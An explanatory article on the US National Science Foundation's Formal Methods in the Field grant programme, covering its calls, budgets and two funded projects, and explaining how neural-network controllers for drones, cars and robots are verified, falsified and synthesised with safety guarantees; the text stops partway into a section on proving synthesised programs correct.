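# NSF Formal Methods in the Field awards on autonomous and cyber-physical systems

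## The programme, its rules and the projects it paid for

Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) was a grant programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research in computing. NSF invited proposals from 2018 to 2025. The programme aimed to bring together computer scientists who prove things about systems and those who build them to work on the same projects. The builders came from networking, operating systems, machine learning and other areas. Some worked on cars, robots, drones and other machines in which a software mistake can hurt someone.

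### The vocabulary, with one drone as the example

Formal methods are techniques based on logic and mathematics for specifying, checking and constructing systems. In its last call for proposals (NSF 24-509), NSF defined them broadly, including modelling and optimization as well as verification. The usual aim is a proof, an argument covering every case the system can meet, including those nobody thought to test.

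Take a delivery drone flying straight towards a wall. Ten times a second its software looks at a camera image, works out how far away the wall is, and decides how hard to brake. The drone is a cyber-physical system: software senses and controls a physical process. (Cars, aircraft, medical devices and the electrical grid are the examples on Vanderbilt University's *FMitF* project page.)

The plant is the physical thing under control, as its equations of motion describe it. Here *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the speed towards it and *u* is the acceleration that the software commands. *d* shrinks at rate *v*, and *v* changes at rate *u*, with a limit *a* on how hard the drone can brake. This describes the whole plant in this toy case, but a real drone needs a dozen or so variables.

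A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. For the drone, it is enough to require that *d* > 0 at every moment.

The part that turns the camera image into a distance is probably a neural network, which makes it a learning-enabled component. Engineers trained it on example images instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can check those rules by reading the code.

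Why not simply fly the drone at the wall many times and see? Because "never" is a claim about all flights, and any test campaign is finite. Suppose each flight has some small chance *p* of ending in the wall. The chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 clean flights an engineer can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To get the bound down to one in a million takes roughly three million clean flights, and the conditions in those flights have to match the conditions in service. No number of flights brings the bound to zero. NSF raised a related worry about learned components in a separate call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures: a fixed test set gives only limited coverage of what such a system may do. (Tests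 can still refute a specification. One crash does it.)

A proof, by contrast, can cover every speed and distance at once. A drone that brakes at rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, so it stops short of the wall if it starts braking fully while its distance from the wall, *d*, is still larger than *v*²/(2*a*). At 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 metres to stop.

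The proof applies only to the drone as the equations describe it. If a tailwind cuts the real braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall if it starts braking at 11, even though the theorem is still true. *2024 NSF Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting Breakout Sessions Summary* (Kosaian, Morris and Tinelli, 2025) lists this gap between a verified model and the real machine as one of the technical challenges that FMitF's own grant holders named at a meeting in November 2024. The argument above also takes *d* as given. If a neural network supplies *d*, the proof also needs some guarantee about the network's errors. For a network that reads camera images, even stating that guarantee is hard, because it requires a mathematical definition of which images count as pictures of a wall 11 metres away.

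### Two kinds of expertise in one proposal

NSF thought that formal methods researchers and system builders worked largely apart, and that as a result builders produced systems with no clear guarantees, while many formal methods rested on assumptions that no realistic system meets. In its first call for proposals, NSF based its remedy on a 1986 lecture by the computer scientist Robin Milner, who argued that system design succeeds only when it is grounded in theory, and that the important ideas in a theory emerge only through long exposure to applications.

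Every proposal to Track I, the research track, needed at least one lead investigator or co-investigator with expertise in formal methods and at least one with expertise in "the field", NSF's term for the area of computing where the project would apply those methods. The team had to attach a collaboration plan that justified the mix of people and described how ideas would keep moving both ways between formal methods and the field. It also had to write a separate section on its contributions to both areas, plan an evaluation that covered limitations as well as successes, and, where appropriate, build a proof of concept.

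The scope rule was stricter than the staffing rule, because NSF excluded proposals whose advances fell mainly in formal methods or mainly in the application field. A proposal to run an existing verification tool on a drone was out of scope because it would add nothing to formal methods. A proposal for a new theorem about hybrid systems was also out of scope if it included no realistic machine to try the theorem on. NSF also excluded work aimed at one particular security attack, although security could be part of a broader effort on correctness. Under the last call, every funded Track I project had to send one formal methods investigator and one field investigator to a yearly meeting.

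This standard is demanding, and one project may not always be able to meet it. A verification researcher may well help a drone company most by carefully applying a ten-year-old technique. Kosaian and colleagues report that some attendees at the 2024 meeting were still asking how to balance the two kinds of contribution in a proposal.

NSF added Track II, "Transition to Practice", in its second call to fund turning research prototypes into tools that other people could use. Applicants had to name a user community or organisation that would adopt the tool early, and NSF strongly encouraged them to work with industry. In its last call, NSF added Track III to fund teaching material, either a new formal methods course or a unit within a course on another subject.

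### Where control systems fitted

The first call for proposals had no obvious place for drone projects. NSF defined "the field" as areas of computing without an established community applying formal methods, and it admitted four: computer networks, cyber-human systems, machine learning, and operating and distributed systems. The call cited cyber-physical systems and robotics as areas where formal methods had already succeeded. A team whose drone carried a neural network could perhaps have applied under machine learning, but a team with an ordinary flight controller could not, and NSF returned out-of-scope proposals without review.

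Within months, NSF added "hybrid/dynamical systems" to the list in its second call, NSF 18-596. A hybrid system combines discrete steps with continuous motion. The drone in the earlier example is one, because its software makes decisions ten times a second while the drone moves continuously. At 10 metres per second it covers a metre between two decisions, so the safe distance is 11 metres, not 10. An analysis of only the software or only the braking equations would miss that metre. NSF asked for techniques that combine discrete and continuous mathematics, and it named controller synthesis (computing a controller from a specification and a model of the plant) among the classical problems that stood to benefit.

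NSF used the label for only one call. In 2019, the next *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* call, NSF 19-613, replaced it with "embedded systems" in a one-line notice that gave no reason. Controllers remained eligible because the new description covered software whose surroundings follow the equations of a dynamical system. But the emphasis moved from control theory towards the onboard computer, including real-time behaviour, unpredictable network traffic and malicious interference. The description no longer mentioned controller synthesis.

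NSF then loosened the list step by step. From NSF 20-613 on, the agency would consider an unlisted field if the applicants made a strong case for it. In NSF 22-618, it opened the programme to every area of computing that lacked an established formal methods community, and kept the five listed areas as priorities. In NSF 24-509, it dropped the condition about communities, so applicants only had to show that formal methods suited their field.

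That condition had always fitted control systems badly. According to Vanderbilt University, several dozen verification tools for hybrid systems had already competed in ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest, around the time NSF listed hybrid systems as a field without an established community. NSF seems to have applied the rule loosely here, which was probably the right choice.

| Call | Proposal deadlines | Fields open to Track I | Track I cap | Track II cap | Planned yearly budget |
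|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-536 | May 2018 | Four areas, none of them control | $1,000,000 | no such track | $8 million |
| NSF 18-596 | January 2019 | Five areas, including hybrid/dynamical systems | $750,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| NSF 19-613 | January 2020 | Five areas, with embedded systems replacing hybrid/dynamical | $750,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| NSF 20-613 | February 2021, 2022 and 2023 | The same areas, or another with a strong case | $750,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
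| NSF 22-618 | February 2023 (reissued terms) | Any computing area without an established formal methods community | $750,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| NSF 24-509 | February 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Any computing area that would benefit | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $10.5 million |

Track III, which appeared only in NSF 24-509, had a cap of $250,000 over three years. Track I projects could last up to four years under every call. Track II projects could last up to 18 months at first and up to two years under the last call.

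The rise in the Track I cap from $750,000 to $1,000,000 restored the figure from the first call. In the revision notes to its second call, NSF described the $750,000 limit as carried over from the first, but the first call's text allows $1,000,000. The total budget hardly changed in 2024, so larger grants meant fewer awards. NSF had expected to make about 12 Track I and 10 Track II awards in a round. Under NSF 24-509 it expected to make 9 Track I and 7 Track II awards, plus 2 for education.

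Tool-building got about a tenth of the money under both arrangements. The first offered ten awards of $100,000 out of $10 million, and the second offered seven of $150,000 out of $10.5 million. A full Track II grant under the last call came to $75,000 a year. Kosaian and colleagues report that researchers in the cyber-physical systems session of the 2024 meeting appreciated the track but thought that it "does not go far enough".

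NSF's estimates for the eight rounds from 2018 to 2025 add up to roughly 150 awards worth $79 million across all of computing. These are planning figures, not a count of grants made.

### Two of the awards

The two projects below are a small selection. One comes from the early tool-building track and the other from the last research round before NSF closed the call.

| | Vanderbilt University | Rutgers University |
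|---|---|---|
| NSF award number | 1918450 | 2525293 |
| Title | Hybrid and Dynamical Systems Verification on the CPS-VO | Abstraction Refinement-guided Program Synthesis for Verifiable Robot Learning |
| Track | II | I |
| Investigators | Taylor Johnson (lead), Joel Rosenfeld | He Zhu (lead) |
| Control or robotics side | Rosenfeld: working out a plant's equations from data | Robot learning |
| Formal methods side | Johnson: verification of hybrid systems and neural networks | Program synthesis and verification |
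| Amount | At most $100,000, the Track II cap of the time | $899,109 |
| Dates | 2019 round | September 2025 to August 2028 |

The Vanderbilt project aimed to give industrial users and students access to existing verification tools through a shared web interface. NSF did not require a mixed team on Track II, but this project had one. Johnson develops verification techniques and software, and his joint papers with Rosenfeld concern system identification, which means working out a physical system's equations from recordings of its motion. The pairing is sensible because a verification tool's results are only as reliable as the equations it is given, as the trouble with the drone's brakes above illustrates. Johnson lists Rosenfeld among the postdoctoral researchers he has mentored.

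Zhu's project at Rutgers aims to replace opaque neural network controllers with readable control programs that engineers can certify before a robot runs them. The abstract in NSF's *FMitF* award record lists warehouse logistics and support for independent living as kinds of work such robots might do. The grant is about $149,000 larger than the cap that applied before 2024.

A project's subject is not enough to establish whether FMitF paid for it; that takes the programme code in the award record or the acknowledgement in a paper. For example, Sriram Sankaranarayanan at the University of Colorado Boulder holds a $600,000 grant, number 2534982, to provide strong safety guarantees for autonomous systems that contain AI. The project would have suited FMitF very well, but NSF files it under artificial intelligence and cyber-physical systems.

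### The closing of the programme and where such proposals go now

NSF has since archived FMitF, but its *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* programme page gives no date or reason. The best evidence for the date is the *Formal Methods in the Field* entry in HigherGov's database of government grants, which lists an NSF update to the notice on June 6, 2025 and an archive date of June 7. NSF 24-509 still lists a deadline of February 17, 2026, so NSF had probably planned at least one more round before it decided to archive the programme. Archiving the programme did not itself end existing grants. The Rutgers project, for example, started almost three months after the archive date, with its full amount already committed.

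Seven weeks after that date, on July 25, 2025, NSF (2025) published a much larger call, Future Computing Research (Future CoRe), numbered NSF 25-543. It gathers eleven computing programmes under one set of rules and replaces three earlier calls. FMitF is not one of those three calls, so Future CoRe is not its official successor, but it is the natural place to send the same proposals. The Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities programme covers the systems themselves, and the Software and Hardware Foundations programme covers verification. Applicants whose work spans both can name both in the title, and NSF staff will then consider a joint review. *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research*, Jason Gigax's notice for the cyber-physical systems research community, names formal verification as one of the areas where the call offers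 opportunities.

A single project can receive a comparable amount, up to $1,000,000 over four years, with typical grants of $150,000 to $250,000 a year. The total budget is far larger, at up to $280 million a year for 400 to 600 awards, but the drone team now competes for it with projects from the rest of computing. Track II has no direct equivalent. The closest may be a cyber-physical systems track for projects that researchers design with a defined group of users, such as infrastructure operators or emergency responders.

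The larger change is that mixed teams, though still welcome, are no longer required. Future CoRe has no rule that a verification proposal include an engineer from the field, or that a robotics proposal include someone who can do formal proofs. NSF also removed the requirement for a collaboration plan from the core programmes that the new call absorbed.

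## Checking a controller before it runs

Suppose the delivery drone's controller is a neural network already trained to brake in front of walls. Before the first flight, a verification researcher can check whether any plausible starting condition leads to a crash. The standard method is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the drone can reach within a given time and checks whether any state in that set is a crash.

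### From specification to verdict

The work starts with the specification. For the drone, the distance *d* only had to stay above zero, but real specifications take more thought. One benchmark in ARCH-COMP, the yearly verification contest, is a car with adaptive cruise control. When the car ahead suddenly slows, the controlled car must keep a gap of 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second the required gap is 52 metres, and it shrinks as the car slows. According to Kosaian and colleagues, the difficulty of writing accurate specifications came up in almost every session at the 2024 meeting of FMitF grant holders, whatever the field.

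Next the engineer models the plant, using a range for anything uncertain. The starting state is a range because no sensor is exact. The equations can also include a disturbance, a quantity that may take any value within fixed bounds at any moment. Abate, Althoff and colleagues note in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that a disturbance can also represent the difference between the equations and the actual system. A proof then has to hold for every possible sequence of disturbance values.

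The next step is to bound how hard the network might brake, given any state in the current range. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so a tool can pass a range of inputs through it layer by layer, keeping at each neuron a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a network is an NP-complete problem, which means that every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Tools therefore usually compute a range that is somewhat too wide.

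The tool uses that range to move the whole set of states forward by one control period, then repeats the process from the resulting set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model for the time covered.

One step can be computed by hand, here with invented numbers. The drone is 39 to 41 metres from the wall and approaches it at 9.5 to 10.5 metres per second. For states in this range, the network outputs a braking rate between 2 and 3 metres per second squared, which stays constant for half a second. If *d* is the initial distance, *v* the initial speed and *b* the braking rate, then after the step the speed is *v* − 0.5*b* and the distance is *d* − 0.5*v* + 0.125*b*.

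- The smallest gap comes from starting close and fast and braking gently: 39 − 5.25 + 0.25 = 34.0 metres.
- The largest comes from starting far away and slow and braking hard: 41 − 4.75 + 0.375 = 36.625 metres.
- The speed ends up between 9.5 − 1.5 = 8.0 and 10.5 − 1.0 = 9.5 metres per second.

The drone moves towards the wall throughout the half second, so it is closest at the end, when it is still at least 34 metres away. The step is therefore safe. If the network keeps braking at 2 m/s² or more until the drone stops, the drone needs at most 10.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 27.6 metres to stop, which leaves more than 11 metres to spare. Both results hold for every starting state in the range.

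### Why the computed set is too large

The hand calculation gives a box that combines any gap from 34.0 to 36.625 metres with any speed from 8.0 to 9.5 metres per second. Some of those combinations are impossible. For example, a drone can't have a gap of 34.0 metres and a speed of 8.0, because it reaches that gap only if it started fast and braked gently, and it is then still moving at 9.5.

Abate and colleagues explain that, for all but the simplest equations, no computable set matches the solutions exactly, so tools deliberately compute a larger set that is certain to contain them. If this larger set misses the wall, the true set does too. A set that left out some real states could not prove that the system avoids the wall.

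This calculation can produce false alarms. Suppose the network brakes harder when the drone is faster, at 3 when the speed is 10.5 and at 2 when it is 9.5, and in proportion between. The fastest drones then slow to 9.0 metres per second and the slowest to 8.5, a range of half a metre per second. The calculation gave a range of one and a half because it included the case of a fast drone braking gently. If a rule requires the drone to be below 9.25 metres per second by this point, every real drone meets it, but the check fails because the box contains speeds up to 9.5.

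Abate and colleagues list three possible verdicts: the system satisfies the specification, the system violates it (often with an example run), or "unknown". An overlap between an oversized set and the unsafe states justifies only "unknown", so a well-designed tool does not report it as a crash. But for an engineer who needs a yes or no, "unknown" may be little better than a false alarm.

The excess also accumulates, because each step starts from the box the previous one produced. If the braking range stays at 2 to 3, the range of speeds grows from 1 metre per second wide to 3 metres per second wide after four steps.

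There are two main ways to reduce this problem. A tool can track how quantities depend on each other, for instance by bounding the network's braking with a formula in the speed instead of two fixed numbers. It can also cut the starting range into small pieces and check each separately, which works well but takes a lot of computation when there are many variables to cut. Neither always succeeds, and no method could, because whether a state is reachable is undecidable for many hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

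### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. In the 2026 round, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, four research groups ran their tools on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware. The table shows how long each tool took to complete a proof on five of the problems.

| Problem | Variables describing the plant | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
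|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor drone reaching a set height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no result | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no result | no proof |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | no result | unknown |

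The quadrotor is the most similar to the delivery drone. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and has to bring the aircraft to a height of about one metre within five seconds. The starting position and velocity may each be off by up to 0.4 in any direction. CORA produced a proof in about half a minute. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after its developers split the starting range into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's developers could prove the property only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each direction, although their simulations suggested that the controller was correct.

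Spacecraft docking has a third as many variables, but nobody has solved it. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. It appears to stay below this limit in simulation, but the set CORA computes "explodes over time", which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the curved shape of the speed limit. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and an engineer cannot easily tell in advance whether a tool will prove a given controller safe or unsafe.

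The results for the robot are more encouraging. Its designers trained one controller in the ordinary way and another on whole ranges of states at once, so that small input errors would matter less. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. Engineers can therefore make a network much easier to verify by training it this way.

Still, these networks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The inputs are quantities such as position and speed, which the controller receives directly. No benchmark includes a camera, so the contest does not test networks like the one that reads the delivery drone's images. The list of solved and unsolved problems also barely changed between 2025 and 2026, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

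### Searching for a crash instead

When the model is too large for reachability analysis, or the system uses a camera, engineers can instead try falsification, an automated search for a scenario in which the system violates its specification. Falsification needs only a simulator that can run the system, not equations that a tool can analyse. In the 2026 contest, three tools each took under seven seconds to show that the controller of a simulated aeroplane violated its specification. JuliaReach's developers did this by starting every variable at its highest permitted value. CORA's developers routinely simulate random runs first and attempt a proof only if no run fails.

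*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes exhaustive testing of cars on real roads as costly, impractical and dangerous. Cars can be tested in a simulator instead, but a crash there may not predict a crash on the road.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested this with a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They came from the University of California, the motorists' association AAA and LG Electronics. Their acknowledgements list NSF grant CNS-1837132 among many funding sources, and *Scenic* (2018), the paper behind one of their tools, lists the same number with a different prefix. Neither paper names FMitF, so the study is good evidence about the method but not a confirmed result of the programme.

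The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source self-driving software. It had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped in the road and then walked on. The team described this in Scenic, a programming language for families of scenarios, and let three things vary: when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A second tool, VerifAI, drew values from these ranges and ran each case in a detailed digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

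The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. VerifAI scored each run by subtracting 2.5 from the smallest distance recorded, so a negative score meant a violation and a small positive score meant the car had barely met the specification. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains how VerifAI can also use such scores to steer later tests towards failures, but in the track study the team only sampled from the chosen ranges.

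Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the specification. The team picked seven cases to repeat at the real site: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian. Setup took eight people half a day, and 23 runs took roughly another half day.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
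|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision with the dummy |
| Passed, close to failures | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 5 | 0 |

Overall, 14 of the 15 runs that should have been safe were safe, or 93.3%. The simulator clearly carried information about the real car, but how much is harder to say, because eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths, and they repeat only two distinct scenarios. The team ran no track tests hand-picked by an engineer, so the study does not measure how much better the automated choice was.

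In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the likely cause was planning, with the car switching back and forth between yielding and overtaking. In the remaining run, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Designers can act on findings like these, which is probably the strongest argument for falsification.

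Falsification cannot show that a system is safe. Even if all 1,294 cases had passed, the rule of thumb for clean drone flights would have put the failure rate below about 0.23%. That limit would apply only in that simulator, to pedestrians who behave as the Scenic program prescribes. A search that steers towards failures does not give even that limit, because its tests are not a random sample.

*ScenicProver* (2025) extends Scenic so that an engineer can prove properties of some components, test others, and combine the evidence into one claim about the system. On two example systems, this gave a stronger result for the same number of tests, given some assumptions about the components. The paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

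### Moving the tools out of the laboratory

The Track II project at Vanderbilt University set out to let people outside the research groups run these tools. NSF's abstract describes a cloud service where visitors would run verification tools without installing anything. The service would be on the CPS Virtual Organization (CPS-VO), a website that NSF supports for researchers on cyber-physical systems. The site would also store tools and benchmarks and let the organisers of ARCH-COMP rerun each other's experiments. The core of the service was HyST, a program that translates a model from one tool's input language into another's without changing its meaning.

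There is little evidence that the plans in the award's abstract were carried out. CPS-VO's *Verification Tool Library* lists about 75 tools, including HyST and CORA, but does not credit the award or give usage figures. It omits CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, the other three tools in the 2026 contest. The contest now reruns every tool on common hardware, but since 2023 it has used a submission server at a Technical University of Munich address. CPS-VO still hosts the forum where participants agree on benchmarks. The Vanderbilt service may have helped in earlier years, but neither the abstract nor the library records any use of it by industrial engineers or students.

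Translation also remains a problem. Sasaki and colleagues report that participants still exchange plant models as MATLAB functions and specifications as a plain text file, and they would like a standard format so that new tools can enter more easily.

A small grant may have been the wrong kind of funding. At the 2024 meeting, researchers in the cyber-physical systems session compared their position with that of Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, which the French research institute INRIA supported continuously for more than a decade. They were frustrated by how hard it is in the United States to find money for "serious long-term tool development", which helps explain their complaint that Track II does too little. They named two federal small-business programmes, SBIR and STTR, as useful sources of money for scaling research up to what industry needs. They also pointed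 out that academics tend to improve how an algorithm's running time grows in theory, while a company cares about how long the program takes on its own model.

### The grant holders' doubts, and some replies

The same session had begun with a success, the verification of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Participants then suggested that such successes may be rare so far, and that researchers should set lower expectations for how much formal methods can do for these systems in the near term.

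The 2026 contest includes a variant of ACAS X, and its results support the caution. Nine small neural networks advise a pilot once a second to climb, descend or carry on while another aircraft approaches on a straight path. CORA and CROWN-Reach each checked eight cases, which combined four initial rates of descent with two assumptions about how the pilot responds. Each tool proved three cases safe and found violations in five. These findings apply to the benchmark, not to ACAS X itself. The specification requires safety for every permitted response by the pilot, but the two tools checked only a pilot who always chooses the worst acceleration and one who always chooses the middle one.

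Session participants named nonlinear dynamics as one of the technical obstacles. The tools handle them reasonably well. CORA analyzed the quadrotor's highly nonlinear equations in half a minute, though only for five seconds of flight.

The contest covers uncertain environments, another of the session's concerns, much less. In the cruise control problem, the car ahead brakes in one fixed way. Only one of the 12 benchmarks, a simple model of a car, has an explicit disturbance in its equations, and that disturbance never exceeds one ten-thousandth.

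The gap between the verified model and the real machine is the most fundamental of these problems, because better algorithms alone will not close it. Kosaian and colleagues explain that full models are often too complex to verify, so researchers verify simplified ones. Even a minor simplification can change the result. Three tools in the contest proved that a network controls a pendulum correctly when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The immrax team modelled the same network as acting continuously and found a run that violates the specification.

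One reply is to widen the model until it surely includes the real machine, but then less can be proved about each machine it covers. In the braking example, a tailwind that reduces braking by up to 1 metre per second squared gives the drone a braking range of 1 to 3 instead of 2 to 3. The worst-case stopping distance then doubles to 55 metres, but the wall is only 39 metres away, so the proof no longer holds.

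Another response is to measure the gap between the simulator and the road. Fremont and colleagues took four of their track runs, fed the recorded conditions back into the simulator, and compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two timed paths in metres or seconds. If engineers could bound this mismatch, a guarantee that held in the simulator with enough margin would also hold on the road. The mismatches were between 5 and 11, against a safety distance of 2.5 metres, so the team concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees. Some of the mismatch came from the software itself, since five simulations of the same case also differed. Engineers can also watch for model errors while the machine is running, which requires a different kind of tool.

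The session's last difficulty concerned engineers' existing models. Many engineers build them in Simulink, a commercial program for drawing control systems as block diagrams. Kosaian and colleagues report that Simulink is a black box without a clear semantics, meaning that no precise public definition specifies what a given diagram does. A verification tool needs such a definition before it can prove anything, so someone has to rebuild the model by hand in another language, and the proof then applies to the rebuilt version.

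## Building a controller that comes with a guarantee

When a check finds a violation or returns "unknown", the engineer has to change the controller and check again. In controller synthesis, the engineer instead starts with a specification and a model of the plant, and an algorithm computes a controller that satisfies the specification in that model.

Engineers can build a controller with a guarantee in two main ways. They can look for a certificate, a mathematical function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and derive the control law from it. This works best for fast physical behaviour with few variables, such as braking. Or they can have an algorithm search for a readable program that handles the task using a few simple facts, such as whether the gripper holds a block. This suits long jobs with many objects, such as packing a box. FMitF funded program search at Rutgers University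 and the University of Texas at Austin.

### Certificates, and a robot that must not hit a wall

A barrier certificate is a function *h* that assigns a number to every state of the system. It must be zero or more in every possible starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must never drop below zero as the system runs. A system with such a function stays safe for all time, and proving this does not require computing its reachable set.

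A barrier certificate proves that an existing controller is safe. To design a new controller, engineers use a control barrier function. In every state where *h* is zero or more, the machine must have at least one command available that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as well. If *h* starts at *h*(0) and the condition always holds, then after time *t* it is still at least *h*(0)·e^(−α*t*), which is never negative. Any rule that always picks a command satisfying the condition is a safe control law.

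In an example with invented numbers, a robot is *d* = 5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at *v* = 4 metres per second. Its maximum braking is *b* = 2 metres per second squared. A suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), which is how far from the wall the robot would stop if it braked fully from now on. Here *h* = 5 − 16/4 = 1 metre.

If the robot brakes at rate *r*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 − *r*/*b*). Without braking, *h* falls at 4 metres per second, and under full braking it stays constant. With α = 1, the condition is −4(1 − *r*/2) ≥ −1, which gives *r* ≥ 1.5. The controller may therefore choose any braking rate from 1.5 to 2 metres per second squared.

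At 9 metres from the wall and the same speed, *h* is 5 and the robot may accelerate slightly. At *h* = 0 it must brake at its maximum rate of 2, which it can do, so the controller always has a permitted command. The constant α sets how late the robot brakes. With α = 0.5 the robot in the example must already brake at 1.75, while with α = 4 it need not brake yet but will have to brake harder later.

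As with the drone's brakes, all of this depends on the value of *b*. If a wet floor limits the real braking to 1.5, the robot needs 16/3 ≈ 5.3 metres to stop and will hit the wall, even though the formula still gives *h* = 1. A distance sensor that reads more than a metre too high is just as dangerous. The formula also needs a margin for the distance the robot covers between decisions. The usual remedy is to put the worst plausible values into the formula, which makes the robot slower on a dry floor.

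In this example, *h* comes from school physics. For a more complicated plant, engineers can write *h* as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use a solver to search for values that meet the conditions. A degree-four polynomial has 15 coefficients if the plant has two variables, but 1,820 if it has 12, like the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP.

### Searching for a program at Rutgers

A robot that stacks blocks must grasp, lift and place each block in the right order while avoiding collisions. Zhu's FMitF project aims to write the top level of such a controller as a program in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of work. Zhu works on programming languages and shares the award with two roboticists, according to the Rutgers Department of Computer Science announcement *CS Professors He Zhu, Kostas Bekris, and Abdeslam Boularias receive NSF Award*.

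Such a program needs tests ("is the gripper holding a block?") and skills ("grasp the block"). Early methods, from 2018, produced programs without loops by imitating a trained neural network. In 2024 Zhu's group built ReGuS, which could write programs with loops, but people still had to design its tests and skills.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced RoboScribe, a tool that learns both, in *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*. The group, which includes Zhu, acknowledges two earlier NSF grants but not the FMitF award, so RoboScribe is the groundwork for the project, not one of its results.

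RoboScribe works with an abstraction, a description that replaces the exact position of everything with a few yes-or-no facts. It refines the abstraction whenever a candidate program fails. *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (2017) had applied the same idea to programs that transform text and matrices. For a robot that must carry a block to a target, the steps are:

1. RoboScribe starts with a single fact, whether the robot has reached the goal. It trains one neural controller by trial and error, with a reward only for success. The controller usually fails because it seldom manages to grasp the block, so it rarely earns a reward.
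2. The tool compares states from the failed runs with the states just before success in human demonstrations. It learns a test that separates them, for example whether the gripper is within a certain distance of the block.
3. That test becomes a subgoal. RoboScribe trains one controller to reach the block and another to bring it to the target, with a reward that now rises as the distance shrinks.
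4. If the new program still fails, the tool splits the task again.

The process always ends after finitely many refinements, with either a program or a report of failure.

RoboScribe builds loops from repetition in the demonstrations. When the test for one placed block also fits the next, RoboScribe puts the steps in a loop. It then works out the order from what the human did. For a tower, it learned to pick a block only when no block with a lower target still has to be placed.

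Cui and colleagues tested RoboScribe on seven simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, including building a five-block tower and opening a drawer to put three cubes inside. They compared it with DeepSet, a neural network designed for scenes with several objects, and with three methods that imitate demonstrations. These baselines made some progress on carrying and pushing blocks but struggled with the other tasks. In the single-block task, RoboScribe reached a success rate of 99.8% with only 10 demonstrations.

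The results on new versions of a task are more mixed. After training on four-block towers, RoboScribe built five-block towers in 55% of attempts and six-block towers in 15%. ReNN, a rival method that learns to stack a few blocks before it tries more, succeeded less than 5% of the time on taller towers but did slightly better than RoboScribe at the heights it had trained on. In another test, the robot had to push three blocks into a tight row, where blocks pushed in the wrong order get in the way. RoboScribe learned the order from new demonstrations without retraining its controllers and succeeded in 86.3% of attempts. DeepSet reached 81.3% after further training.

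The ordering rule is as valid for six blocks as for four, so the failures on taller towers probably come from the neural controllers. RoboScribe accepts a program when its success rate over sampled runs reaches a threshold the user sets, which does not prove that the program is correct.

Better training might make the skills more reliable. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cago, a method from the same group. Cago counts how often the robot has come close to each moment of a demonstration, finds the latest moment that the robot reaches regularly, and sets the next practice goal near that point. The team tested it on 11 simulated tasks for robot arms and hands, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. Cago had higher final success rates than four other methods on the hardest arm tasks, and it was the only one to do well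 on the three tasks with the most variables. The paper contains no program synthesis or verification of the resulting controllers. It credits one of the same earlier grants.

### Proving the program correct

*He Zhu's Research Statement* explains how to add the missing proof. The proof has one layer for the program's logic and another for the neural controllers the program calls.

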